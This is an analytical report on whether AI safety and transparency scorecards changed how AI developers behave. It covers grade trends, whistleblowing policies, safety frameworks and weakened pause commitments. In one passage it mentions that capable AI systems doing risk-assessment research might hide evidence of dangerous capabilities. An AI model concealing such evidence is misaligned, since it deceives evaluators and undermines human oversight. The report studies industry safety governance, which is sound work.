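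IBM and AI21 Labs also released the weights of their models graded in 2025, after offering those graded in 2024 only through their own services. The index is unlikely to have caused this change, because it has only one indicator for open weights, and releasing them has much larger commercial consequences.

All three companies sell mainly to other businesses, which often want to know what data a model was trained on and how it was tested before building on it. IBM advertises Granite on trust and governance, and some companies told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part in 2024 because customers had asked about transparency. The three may therefore have wanted to be open anyway, and the index gave them a list of what to publish and a ranking to advertise. But selling to businesses is not enough to make a company open, since Amazon, which Wan and colleagues put in the same category, scored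 39. The Stanford institute that hosts the index has partnerships with IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues state that the partnerships did not affect the scores, and Google's score of 41 suggests that a partnership does not guarantee a high score.

The companies whose models raise the most serious safety concerns have not improved their transparency scores. Wan and colleagues report that developers are most secretive about the models thought to have used the most computing power.

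Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, finished near the middle of the 2025 index. Four of them took fourth to seventh place, and Meta came ninth, just behind DeepSeek. Wan and colleagues conjecture that the largest companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. If so, a scorecard would lead these companies to disclose enough to avoid a very low rank, but little more.

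Amazon's record fits this conjecture. It came last in 2023 with 12 points, gained 29 in the next edition and has stayed near that level since. But a company with 12 points also has more room to improve than one with 50. Meta and OpenAI fit less well. They had the best scores of the five in 2023 and the worst in 2025, when Meta was much closer to the bottom of the table than to the top.

The five companies could also have similar scores because they publish similar documents. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. If each company's points were spread at random, they would match on only about 51. Large developers have staff to write usage policies and other public documents, which earn points. They also have strong reasons to keep their training data and computing power secret, including copyright lawsuits and competition. They would therefore score near the middle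 even if they ignored the index. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

Their place in the middle also depends on what graders measure and which companies they include. In the study of White House commitments, these five and Microsoft, also a Forum member, took the top six places, and IBM came seventh. Companies earned credit in that study for steps such as testing models for dangerous abilities and reporting their capabilities, but few of its criteria covered how companies had built the models.

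The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the researchers wrote the index's data indicators to match the EU's template. Wan and colleagues expect scores to rise as a result. If a company that sells in Europe scores better on training data in the next edition, it will be hard to tell whether the company was responding to the index or to the law.

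## Safety grades from one edition to the next

Unlike the Transparency Index, the AI Safety Index also grades some of what companies do, such as how they test their models. Its scores rose during 2025 and slipped in 2026. No company has scored above a C+ in any of the four editions.

The table shows each company's score out of 4.3 and its letter grade. The first column comes from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). The last row compares only companies that appeared in both editions.

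| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C−) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) |
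| xAI | 0.75 (D−) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 (F) |
| Top grade | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Average change, same companies | – | +0.32 | +0.24 | −0.16 |

The average for all graded companies was almost the same in the fourth edition (1.27) as in the first (1.25). But the institute has added DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral since 2024, and all three have low scores. The six companies graded in every edition averaged 1.25, 1.57, 1.74 and then 1.63.

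### How much of the change came from the grading

The largest average rise, 0.32, came between the first two editions, when the institute also changed its method most. It cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33 and dropped a penalty for companies that did not engage with its survey. The penalty was "one grade step" in the transparency domain, apparently a full point, which would have lowered a company's overall score by 0.17. OpenAI declined to take part in 2024 but answered the survey in 2025. Its overall score rose by 0.78, the largest gain by any company between two editions. Its transparency score rose from 0.88 to 3.00, which accounts for 0.35 of that gain.

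In the next edition, Z.ai's score rose by 0.50 and DeepSeek's by 0.65, while the other five companies' scores rose by an average of 0.11. The Future of Life Institute had acknowledged that its method was "rather Western-centric", and in December 2025 it began giving reviewers notes on how Chinese regulation shapes what companies do and publish. The institute also credited DeepSeek's staff with speaking out more about extreme risks. But DeepSeek's flagship model was R1 in both editions, so its better grade does not reflect a safer new model.

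The institute also moved lobbying from the governance domain to information sharing. In July 2025, reviewers had marked down OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta on governance for lobbying against safety laws. Once lobbying no longer counted toward governance, their scores in that domain rose by 0.84, 0.80 and 0.43. The scores of Anthropic and xAI, which had earned credit for supporting some regulation, fell by 0.88 and 0.65. Anyone following only the governance grades might have thought that Anthropic's governance had become much worse.

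In July 2026, scores clearly fell in risk assessment, governance and information sharing, where the institute had kept the same indicators. The two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, are in the current harms domain, which can explain at most 0.02 of the 0.16 fall in the overall score. The eight companies in both editions averaged 1.54 in that domain in December, and their July letter grades imply an average between 1.44 and 1.79. The domain makes up a sixth of the overall score. The new indicators may have offset better results on the safety tests.

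A change of reviewers could explain the whole fall. Suppose the two reviewers who left after December had graded about two-thirds of a letter higher than the other six, and the one who joined graded like those six. If everyone had graded every domain, the average would have dropped by 0.16 even if no company had changed. The institute could test this by publishing the average grades from the four reviewers who have served on all four panels.

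The reviewers may also have become more demanding. In December 2025 the panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a B for risk assessment, although no company had run a human uplift trial or obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. In July 2026 the reviewers made the same two criticisms and gave both companies a C+. AI models had become much more capable in the meantime, and tests that are good enough for one model may be insufficient for a stronger one. The 2024 grading sheets define a D in this domain as tests "insufficient to gauge risk levels", so a company can get a lower grade for the same work even if the wording of the standard never changes.

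The panel has also been inconsistent in a company's favor. Anthropic ran a human uplift trial before the July 2025 edition but not in its next round of testing, yet its risk assessment score rose from 2.50 to 3.18.

### Which domains improved

The next table gives the average domain scores of the six companies that have appeared in every edition. The July 2026 figures are ranges because they come from letter grades.

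| Domain | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.65 | 1.31 | 2.12 | 1.5–1.9 |
| Current harms | 1.78 | 2.08 | 1.53 | 1.5–1.9 |
| Safety frameworks | 0.74 | 1.44 | 1.94 | 1.7–2.1 |
| Existential safety | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.6–1.1 |
| Governance | 1.35 | 1.74 | 1.79 | 1.3–1.8 |
| Information sharing | 1.34 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.0–2.3 |

About three-quarters of the gain between December 2024 and December 2025 came from safety frameworks and information sharing, the two domains that depend most on what companies publish. In December 2024, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published a framework. By July 2025, Meta had published one too, and xAI had published a draft. The improvement in information sharing is less certain, because the institute replaced most of that domain's indicators between the first two editions.

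Risk assessment is closer to what companies do, but its scores have gone up and down without a lasting gain. Scores for current harms have not clearly improved either. In December 2025 the institute replaced two of its tests of whether models resist attack, so the drop that year is hard to interpret.

Existential safety has been the weakest domain in all four editions. Meta, xAI and Z.ai received an F in it each time. Anthropic's grades were D+, D, D and D+, and Google DeepMind's were D, D−, D and D. OpenAI fell from a D− to an F, then rose to a D and later a D+.

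In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked every company to publish a "first concrete plan, however imperfect" for controlling the human-level or superhuman AI it hoped to build. A year later, according to the institute, reviewers found that even the three best performers had "no explicit safety strategy". Those three companies scored above the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

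Companies may be unable to satisfy the panel on this point, however much they care about their grades. One reviewer wanted them to show that the risk is below an acceptable threshold, and nobody yet knows how to do that for a system more capable than people. This difficulty doesn't explain the Fs, because companies can get a D by publishing safety research and supporting outsiders who do it, and most of the lower-graded companies have done little of either.

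### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI's first two rounds are even harder to compare. Chow reported that in October 2024 SaferAI rated Anthropic's risk management "moderate", with a score of 2.2 out of 5. It rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak" and Meta and Mistral "very weak", and gave xAI a 0. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes the rating system, in which a company needed more than 4 points to be rated "strong".

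In July 2025 SaferAI switched to percentages. Anthropic got 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. None rated better than "weak", and Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored lower than in the first round.

The two rounds' scores are not directly comparable, because the first covered how companies tested their models for flaws, analysed threats and reduced risks, while the second covered only their safety frameworks. That makes it hard to interpret Anthropic's apparent nine-point fall, from 2.2 out of 5 (equivalent to 44%) to 35%. The narrower scope hurt Google DeepMind, which does good safety research but, according to SaferAI's founder, makes few firm commitments in its policies. It helped xAI, whose score rose from 0 to 18% because it now had a draft framework to grade.

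The December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues extended the assessment to twelve companies, but it is not a third measurement of the original ones. Its scores for Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind are within a point of the July scores, and the version of Anthropic's framework it assessed was already in force in July.

The study shows that companies could improve most easily in governance. The median company scored 20% in that area, while a framework that combined every company's best provisions would score 75%. In risk analysis the figures were 17% and 28%. Companies could therefore greatly raise their governance scores by copying one another, but none has a good example of risk analysis to copy. Many of the missing governance provisions are routine in other industries. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on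 internal audit. If companies respond to ratings, their governance scores should rise first.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments when they revised their frameworks. Without a record of what changed and why, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

SaferAI updated its ratings in October 2025 and again in July 2026. The AI Safety Index panel, using SaferAI's indicators, found no general improvement in frameworks between December 2025 and July 2026. The panel raised Anthropic from a C+ to a B− and Meta from a D+ to a C−, left OpenAI at a C+, and lowered Google DeepMind from a C+ to a C and xAI from a D+ to a D.

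### Do the lowest-graded companies improve most?

In the AI Safety Index, the companies that started with the highest scores have improved more than those that started with the lowest. The top three in December 2024 had gained 0.65 points on average by July 2026, while the bottom three had gained 0.11, so the gap between the two groups grew from 0.83 to 1.37. If companies improve because bad grades embarrass them, those with the worst grades should have improved most.

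Companies that got an F overall improved in the next edition. Meta gained 0.41 after its F in 2024, and Z.ai and DeepSeek gained 0.50 and 0.65 after theirs in July 2025. Shame may have prompted these gains, but chance could also produce them through regression to the mean, as it could with KLD's pollution ratings. In the index, chance includes which reviewers graded the company and what evidence they saw.

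Suppose a company's practices deserve a score of 1.0, but each panel is equally likely to score it 0.4 too high or 0.4 too low. If one panel scores it too low, it gets 0.6, which is an F. Its next score will be 1.0 on average, so it can expect to gain 0.4 points without changing its practices.

A real improvement should last longer than a lucky score. Of the three companies that improved, only Meta kept all of its gain, and it added to it in both later editions. In July 2026, Z.ai lost about half of its gain, while DeepSeek lost most of its gain and went back to an F. The next edition will be another test, since xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all got an F in July.

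Regression to the mean cannot explain the growing gap between the top and bottom groups, because it would have narrowed the gap. The leaders may have widened their lead because they had more staff to write documents and answer questions, or because they cared more about safety to begin with.

Meta and xAI show how little a grade predicts about what a company does next. In December 2025 both had a D, with scores only 0.07 points apart, and both presumably faced similar embarrassment. By July 2026 Meta's score had risen by 0.22 points and xAI's had fallen by 0.52. Axios reported that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

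Meta would have risen to fourth in July even if its score had not improved from December's 1.10, because Z.ai, in fifth, scored 0.88.

Whether a company answered the survey explains some of the difference. Meta answered in 2026 after ignoring the two previous surveys, and its information sharing grade rose from a D− to a D+. xAI stopped answering after the first three editions, and its information sharing grade fell from a C to a D and its governance grade from a D to an F. In December, reviewers had learned from xAI's survey answers how it handled whistleblowers. The lower grades in information sharing and governance account for at least 0.23 points of xAI's fall, although it may have lost some of those points for reasons unrelated to the survey.

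Companies have often done well in the edition in which they first answered the survey. OpenAI had the largest gain of any company when it first answered in July 2025, and Meta had the only gain when it first answered in July 2026. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both first answered in December 2025, but Google DeepMind gained 0.32 and Anthropic only 0.03. Answering the survey is a response to the index, because the survey would not exist without it, but it changes what a company discloses rather than its practices.

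### Do companies improve after their first grade?

Eight companies have received at least two grades. Their scores rose by an average of 0.31 between their first and second editions, and all later changes average almost exactly zero. This is what one would expect if companies quickly fixed whatever was easiest and then stopped.

However, six of these eight companies got their first and second grades in the same two editions, between which the institute changed its method most. Any company might have scored higher under the new method. The other two, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, joined later. DeepSeek gained 0.65 in its second edition, when companies that had been in the index longer gained 0.17 on average. Alibaba lost 0.11 when the others lost 0.17. Both did better than the others, but Alibaba's advantage is tiny and DeepSeek's gain did not last. Mistral has had only one grade.

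### The missing comparison group

To find out what the grades changed, a researcher would need to know how the same companies would have behaved without them. Ungraded companies are a poor comparison because they are usually smaller or further behind.

Other scorecards also complicate the comparison. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that SaferAI released its second round of grades on 17 July 2025, the date on the second edition of the AI Safety Index. Both graded the same five companies, so a later change at any of them could be a response to either scorecard, or to neither.

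Researchers could still build a partial comparison from companies that joined the index late. A panel could use archived documents to grade Mistral as it stood in December 2024 and at each later edition. If the same reviewers, using the same indicators, found that the six original companies had improved more than Mistral over that period, that would be some evidence that grading helped. But Mistral is only one company, and it differs from the others in size and in the laws that apply to it.

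Regrading old evidence would also solve the problem of changing standards. If the July 2026 panel graded the December 2024 files without knowing their date, the institute could see how much of each company's change in grade came from the company and how much from the panel.

Even with those improvements, a series of grades could at best show which companies and domains changed by more than the usual disagreement between panels, and roughly when they changed, but not why.

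So far, publishing grades has not been enough to bring companies up to the standard the panel considers adequate. Anthropic has had the highest score in every edition, and its score has barely moved since July 2025. In existential safety, no company has risen above a D+ in 19 months.

Grades can fall even if a scorecard is improving what companies do. For example, if competition lowered the average score by 0.3 points between two editions and the scorecard raised it by 0.2, the average would still fall by 0.1.

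## Tracing particular company changes back to the scorecards

The history of a single change is sometimes better evidence of a scorecard's influence than a series of grades. If a scorecard prompted the change, its publisher should have asked for something similar beforehand, and no law, scandal or campaign should have put more pressure on the company to make it. The case is stronger if the company named the scorecard as a reason, or if similar companies that weren't graded did not make the same change.

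Even when a company makes a change that closely matches a scorecard's recommendation, this does not prove that the scorecard influenced it. Graders tend to ask for things that lawyers, employees and campaigners also want, and the company may have already planned the change. The evidence supports only a rough judgment that influence is likely, that it is possible, or that there is no sign of it.

### How many requests companies met

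The Future of Life Institute recommended improvements for each company in its July and December 2025 indexes. The July list has 20 requests, including one addressed to all the companies. The December list has 32, if the two requests to DeepSeek for a whistleblower policy count as one. The institute's July 2026 report, with evidence up to 3 June, is detailed enough to judge the outcome of 43 of these 52 requests. The other nine include some whose outcome outsiders cannot easily tell, such as rebuilding OpenAI's safety teams.

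The table separates requests for a change in practice from requests that a company could meet mainly with a document, a survey answer or a signature. A request for both counts as a change in practice. "Partly adopted" means the company moved in the requested direction but clearly fell short of the request.

| Request | Adopted | Partly adopted | Not adopted | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, documents and signatures | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
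| July 2025, changes in practice | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| December 2025, documents and signatures | 0 | 1 | 14 | 0 |
| December 2025, changes in practice | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |

No company fully adopted any of the 43 recommendations. Anthropic came closest by publishing a whistleblowing policy, which the institute now treats as public, although the policy covers only some kinds of misconduct. The only reversal was at Z.ai. The institute credited it in December 2025 with saying more about how it assesses risk, but in July 2026 the reviewers found little to assess and gave it an F in that domain.

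Adoption differed greatly by where a company is based. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI partly adopted 15 of the 24 requests addressed to them. The three Chinese companies partly adopted one of 17, when Alibaba's model did better on safety tests. The institute thinks Chinese companies may put more effort into following government rules and draft standards than into voluntary commitments, so a request from an American nonprofit may have little influence on them.

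The five Western companies partly adopted 7 of 11 requests for documents and 8 of 13 requests for changes in practice. These shares are about the same, although companies that did the easiest things first would have met a larger share of the requests for documents. One reason is that many of the requests about practice were loosely worded. For example, the institute asked Meta to improve the "breadth, depth and rigor" of its risk assessments, and almost any new test would count as a step towards that. Meta accounts for four of the eight partly adopted requests about practice.

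The four document requests that these companies did not meet were all for documents that would restrict their later decisions. The institute wanted Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to set measurable danger thresholds, and xAI to define who must do what when a model crosses one. The companies were more willing to describe arrangements they already had. As for the requested changes in practice, OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept opposing state safety laws, and Google DeepMind did not hire financially independent evaluators.

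Several of these judgements could be decided differently. Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta get partial credit for whistleblowing because they described their policies in the institute's survey, which the institute publishes. Without that credit, the Western companies would count as having partly adopted only 4 of the 11 document requests. The December requests had been public for only six months when evidence collection ended. A company that did what the institute asked may have done so because a law required it.

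### What the laws required, and from when

California's governor signed SB 53 in late September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, review it every year, and justify any material change within 30 days. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They must also give staff an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

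New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar rules for frameworks but allows only 72 hours for most incident reports. Illinois's SB 315, passed after California's law, repeats many of the same duties and adds an annual audit by an independent third party, which graders had long wanted.

In the European Union, duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign it agree to set measurable risk thresholds, to develop or release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and to put someone in charge of overseeing those risks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta declined.

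SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and the EU code overlap heavily with what the scorecards measure. In its July 2026 grading sheets, the Future of Life Institute prints the relevant clauses beside the companies' frameworks. It also notes that five companies published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

Anthropic's two safety frameworks show how much a law can add to a company's voluntary commitments. Anthropic has had a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, and it now also keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework, updated in March 2026, to satisfy the law. The compliance framework counts harm as large-scale if a single incident kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage, which is close to the threshold in California's law. It also covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which the voluntary policy leaves out.

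However, the American laws cannot explain every change. They do not require a company to answer a nonprofit's survey, publish its whistleblowing policy online or keep a pledge to pause. SB 53 also passed too late to explain a document a company finished by August 2025, unless the company was preparing for the bill before it passed.

### Whistleblowing policies at Anthropic and its rivals

OpenAI was the first of these companies to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (December 2025) reports that this followed complaints from insiders in July 2024 that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to block such reports. The first AI Safety Index appeared in December 2024, so it played no part in this change.

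In its July 2025 edition, the institute asked Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to match OpenAI. In the same month, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, began a campaign called Publish Your Policies. More than 35 people and organisations, including former employees of AI companies, signed its open call, and AIWI also lobbied the companies in private. California passed its law two months later.

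By early November Anthropic was preparing to publish its whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) asked any company with a private whistleblowing policy to explain why it kept the policy private. Anthropic gave no reason and wrote, "We expect to share more publicly in the near future." The institute counted this statement as progress before Anthropic had shared more. The institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), part of the evidence for the December edition, notes that Anthropic's website already listed three channels through which staff could report safety concerns.

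Anthropic had published its whistleblowing policy by 18 December. The policy covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Other misconduct falls under unpublished internal policies. Staff can report anonymously through an outside company's software. Reports go to the executive responsible for the scaling policy, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls Anthropic the first major AI company to publish such a policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal.

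Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy two weeks before California law required it to offer staff an anonymous reporting channel, so it had to get its procedures in order anyway. But it did not have to make them public. The EU code, which Anthropic had signed, mentions publishing the policy on a website only as one example of good practice. The law made publication easier, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose to publish.

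Anthropic published its full policy within about five months of two outside groups asking it to. Together, the requests probably had some influence. The index alone may have had some, but this is less certain because AIWI asked for the same thing in the same month and pushed harder for it. A company with no interest in openness could also have ignored both groups. Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta received the same request and had still not published a full policy by June 2026. AIWI's founder told Transformer that an AI company he did not name had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

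The index had a smaller but clearer effect on Google DeepMind and Meta. Google DeepMind in 2025 and Meta in 2026 described their private policies in response to its survey, so the index probably influenced these disclosures. Meta also told the institute that it was writing new rules for reporting any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk. SB 53 uses the same words, so Meta's lawyers were evidently working from the statute, and the index is unlikely to have prompted the new rules.

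It is harder to say whether employees are any safer. The institute scores the policies on 29 points, such as whether they protect former staff and whether someone must acknowledge a report within seven days. Anthropic averages 5.7 out of 10, Google 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4, so the text of Google's unpublished policy is about as good as that of the two published ones. None of the three earns any points for measuring how well its system works in practice, although Anthropic's policy promises monitoring and reviews. Publication has brought a modest gain, because an Anthropic employee can now show an outside lawyer part of the rules, and journalists can ask whether the company follows them.

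### xAI's safety framework

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, xAI and other companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By the end of 2024, both SaferAI and the AI Safety Index had given xAI poor grades. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025.

Given the order of events, either scorecard could have prompted the draft, but the Seoul pledge explains it better. Seven of the twelve companies on METR's December 2025 list of published frameworks, including Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA, have never appeared in the AI Safety Index, so companies evidently wrote frameworks without being graded by the institute. But the pledge was not always enough. Z.ai and Mistral also made it and still had no framework in mid-2026, even though the institute had reminded Z.ai of its pledge in July 2025.

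It is harder to tell whether the scorecard influenced the final version. On 17 July 2025 the institute asked xAI to bring its draft up to the standard of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, and xAI published the finished document 34 days later, on 20 August. That is little time to write such a document from scratch, but xAI already had a draft, and a low grade could have led it to finish sooner. The European rules could also explain the timing, since they began to apply on 2 August and the chapter of the EU code that xAI signed requires a framework.

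xAI had other reasons to repair its reputation that summer. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok had made racially charged statements after what xAI called an unauthorised change to its system prompt. The company responded by publishing the prompts and promising to keep them up to date. It had a specific embarrassment to answer and said what it was doing about it. There is no comparable statement linking the framework to a grade.

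The institute's reviewers liked the numbers in the finished framework, such as its aim of preventing events that could kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. But the framework does not identify who decides whether to release a model, and it states that the benefits of release may outweigh a risk found in testing. The institute gave xAI a D+ for the draft framework in July 2025 and another D+ for the final version in December.

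In December the institute asked for wider coverage, named responsibilities and procedures for acting on warning signs. xAI had not updated its framework by June 2026. So scorecards may have affected when xAI finished its framework, but there is no sign that they affected how xAI makes decisions about its models.

### Meta's fuller framework

Meta replaced its safety framework on 7 April 2026 with a longer one, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Much of it matches what the Future of Life Institute had asked for four months earlier. The institute wanted it to be clearer who has authority to release models, and the new framework gives that authority to Meta's Chief AI Officer, supported by a Director of Alignment and Risk. The institute also wanted broader risk assessment, and Meta added loss of human control over an AI system to the risks it covers. It asked for fuller disclosure, and Meta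 promised a report on the risks of each major release and a public description of how its models should behave.

Most of these additions also match the law. SB 53 requires a company to explain how it reviews risks before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company, and how it makes sure that staff follow the framework. Meta promises to give the authorities summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, and California requires large developers to send it such summaries. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also revised their frameworks between February and April 2026. A shared deadline is a more natural explanation for three companies' revisions in one season than three separate responses to a grade.

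The company had also reorganised its AI work in 2025 and created the post of Chief AI Officer. The institute's reviewers noticed a more serious attitude to the risks of advanced AI afterwards. A new executive might well have wanted a new framework even if nobody had asked for one. But the same executive might also have paid more attention to a poor grade than the previous leaders did, so the index could still have influenced the decision.

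Meta probably did not write the document mainly for graders, because it removed its promise to stop developing a model that reached the most dangerous level. Reviewers criticised the removal, and a company trying only to satisfy graders would have kept the promise.

The index may have influenced the framework, but the law and the new leadership are better explanations. The index probably did get Meta to answer its survey. In December 2025 the institute asked Meta to do so, and the request also mentioned signing the EU code and taking part in international voluntary standards. Meta answered the next survey, but it did not sign the code or submit anything to the G7's voluntary reporting scheme for AI companies.

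There is also some evidence that Meta changed its practice. Reviewers found that it had run more internal and external tests of its models by mid-2026, but they still found no tests for manipulation and gave it a D+ for risk assessment. No evidence links the extra testing more closely to the index than to the law or the new managers.

### The pause commitments that companies weakened

The table shows how the top four companies reworded their pause commitments, as the Future of Life Institute and METR quote them.

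| Company | Earlier promise | Later version | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | "we would put on hold further deployment or development" | The response "may involve" a hold, and then no commitment at all | February and September 2025 |
| OpenAI | "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed" | Development halts at the highest danger level until safeguards are ready, but requirements may change if a rival releases a risky system | April 2025 |
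| Anthropic | "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" | February 2026 |
| Meta | "we will stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" | April 2026 |

The changes differ in size. OpenAI retained a promise to halt. To loosen its safeguards, it would have to admit publicly that it was doing so, show that the overall risk of severe harm did not rise, and stay more protective than the rival. METR counted Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework among those with conditions for halting development, but the institute finds no commitment in the same version. Both findings can be correct, because a company can describe circumstances in which it might stop without promising to stop.

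All four companies had also signed the Seoul commitments, agreeing not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. This public promise, made at an intergovernmental summit, did not hold them to the stricter wording either.

Anthropic explained in its revised policy that it feared that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. The company now separates what it expects to do regardless of its rivals from a more ambitious list of measures for the whole industry, and says of the latter that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". OpenAI's clause about rivals implies a similar worry. The quoted changes at Google DeepMind and Meta come with no explanation, so their motives are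 less certain.

One explanation is that competition outweighed reputation. The wording of Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises supports this, since both depend on what competitors do. In June 2026, both companies also endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has expressed support for a pause too. According to the institute, all of them would stop only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time and could check on one another. These conditions suggest that the companies see some point in pausing but object to doing it alone.

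On the other reading, the old promises were unworkable. The companies made them when dangerous capabilities were still distant, without knowing which safeguards would be adequate or how to prove that they were. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI systems will do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and that capable systems might hide evidence. It would be hard to say with confidence that such a model had crossed a threshold, or that a safeguard was good enough to let work resume. On this view, Anthropic was more honest to replace a promise it might not keep with plans it expected to carry out.

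Unworkable thresholds are a plausible reason for companies to revise their promises, but they do not explain these particular changes very well. A company with an unworkable threshold could have written a better one and still promised to stop there. Anthropic instead made its promise depend on having a significant lead, which has nothing to do with whether anyone can measure the danger. Competition better explains the changes at Anthropic and OpenAI, although the two explanations partly overlap, since a promise to stop alone may be unworkable because rivals would not stop.

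These changes do not clearly show that the companies defied the scorecards. The institute's lists of requests in July and December 2025 did not mention pause commitments, even though OpenAI had loosened its promise before the first list and Google DeepMind had dropped its own before the second. The institute did not ask Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse course until July 2026.

The panel raised its marks for Anthropic's and Meta's safety frameworks in the edition after the companies removed their promises, because other parts of the frameworks had improved. There is no sign that the scorecards slowed the retreat from these promises. But the framework grades gave companies little reason to keep them, so the episode shows less about how companies respond to a penalty than it would if the graders had penalized the change heavily.

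## What companies, their staff and the graders say about the effect

Documents and dates do not establish why Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy or why Meta rewrote its safety framework. The people who made those decisions know more, but they have said little publicly about how much a grade influenced them. The closest thing to their testimony is a set of interviews about an older scorecard, Ranking Digital Rights, which has graded large internet and telecommunications companies on privacy and free expression since 2015.

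### Interviews about an older scorecard

Ranking Digital Rights works much like the Transparency Index. Its researchers read what companies tell their users and score each company on many small items, such as whether it explains why it removes posts. Kogen, a media researcher at Temple University, was paid to evaluate the ranking in 2018, when it covered 26 companies, and later drew on that work in *From Statistics to Stories* (2024). According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Kogen reviewed internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the ranking had "clear influence".

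This is weaker support than it sounds. Kogen's article is mainly about whether campaigners can use such rankings to get their message across. Kogen's summary for general readers, in Ranking Digital Rights' *Using Data to Support Social Movements* (2022), covers only the interviews with the 14 civil society groups. Neither that summary nor the one by the Transparency Index team names a policy that a company changed or identifies who inside a company argued for changing it. The Transparency Index team also has a reason to welcome Kogen's conclusion, because evidence that one index works helps justify another.

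Kogen describes how scores can affect companies through campaigners and the press. Journalists are wary of activists because activists take sides. Scores from a credible organisation make an activist's complaint look more objective, and they give a newspaper evidence of misconduct that it would otherwise have to pay to uncover. The scores also cover so many subjects that groups working on children's rights or on democracy can each find useful figures. One interviewee suggested using a drop in a company's score to show that the company had grown too close to an authoritarian government.

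Many of the 14 groups did not know how to use the data. Each edition contained tens of thousands of data points, and the groups were often small and overworked. Many wanted Ranking Digital Rights to pick out the relevant figures for them. This finding is more believable than the general claim of influence, because Ranking Digital Rights published it on its own website even though it is unflattering.

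Access Now, a digital rights group, sent letters to 14 companies, each about one recommendation from the scorecard. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Access Now calls on 14 big tech companies* lists replies from five: Yahoo, VK, Kakao, Meta and Microsoft. Yahoo described how it carries out its human rights commitments, VK pointed to its existing reports, and Kakao gave some information about its internal processes. These three answered a request for change by describing what they already did, as Google DeepMind and Meta later did when the Future of Life Institute asked about whistleblowing.

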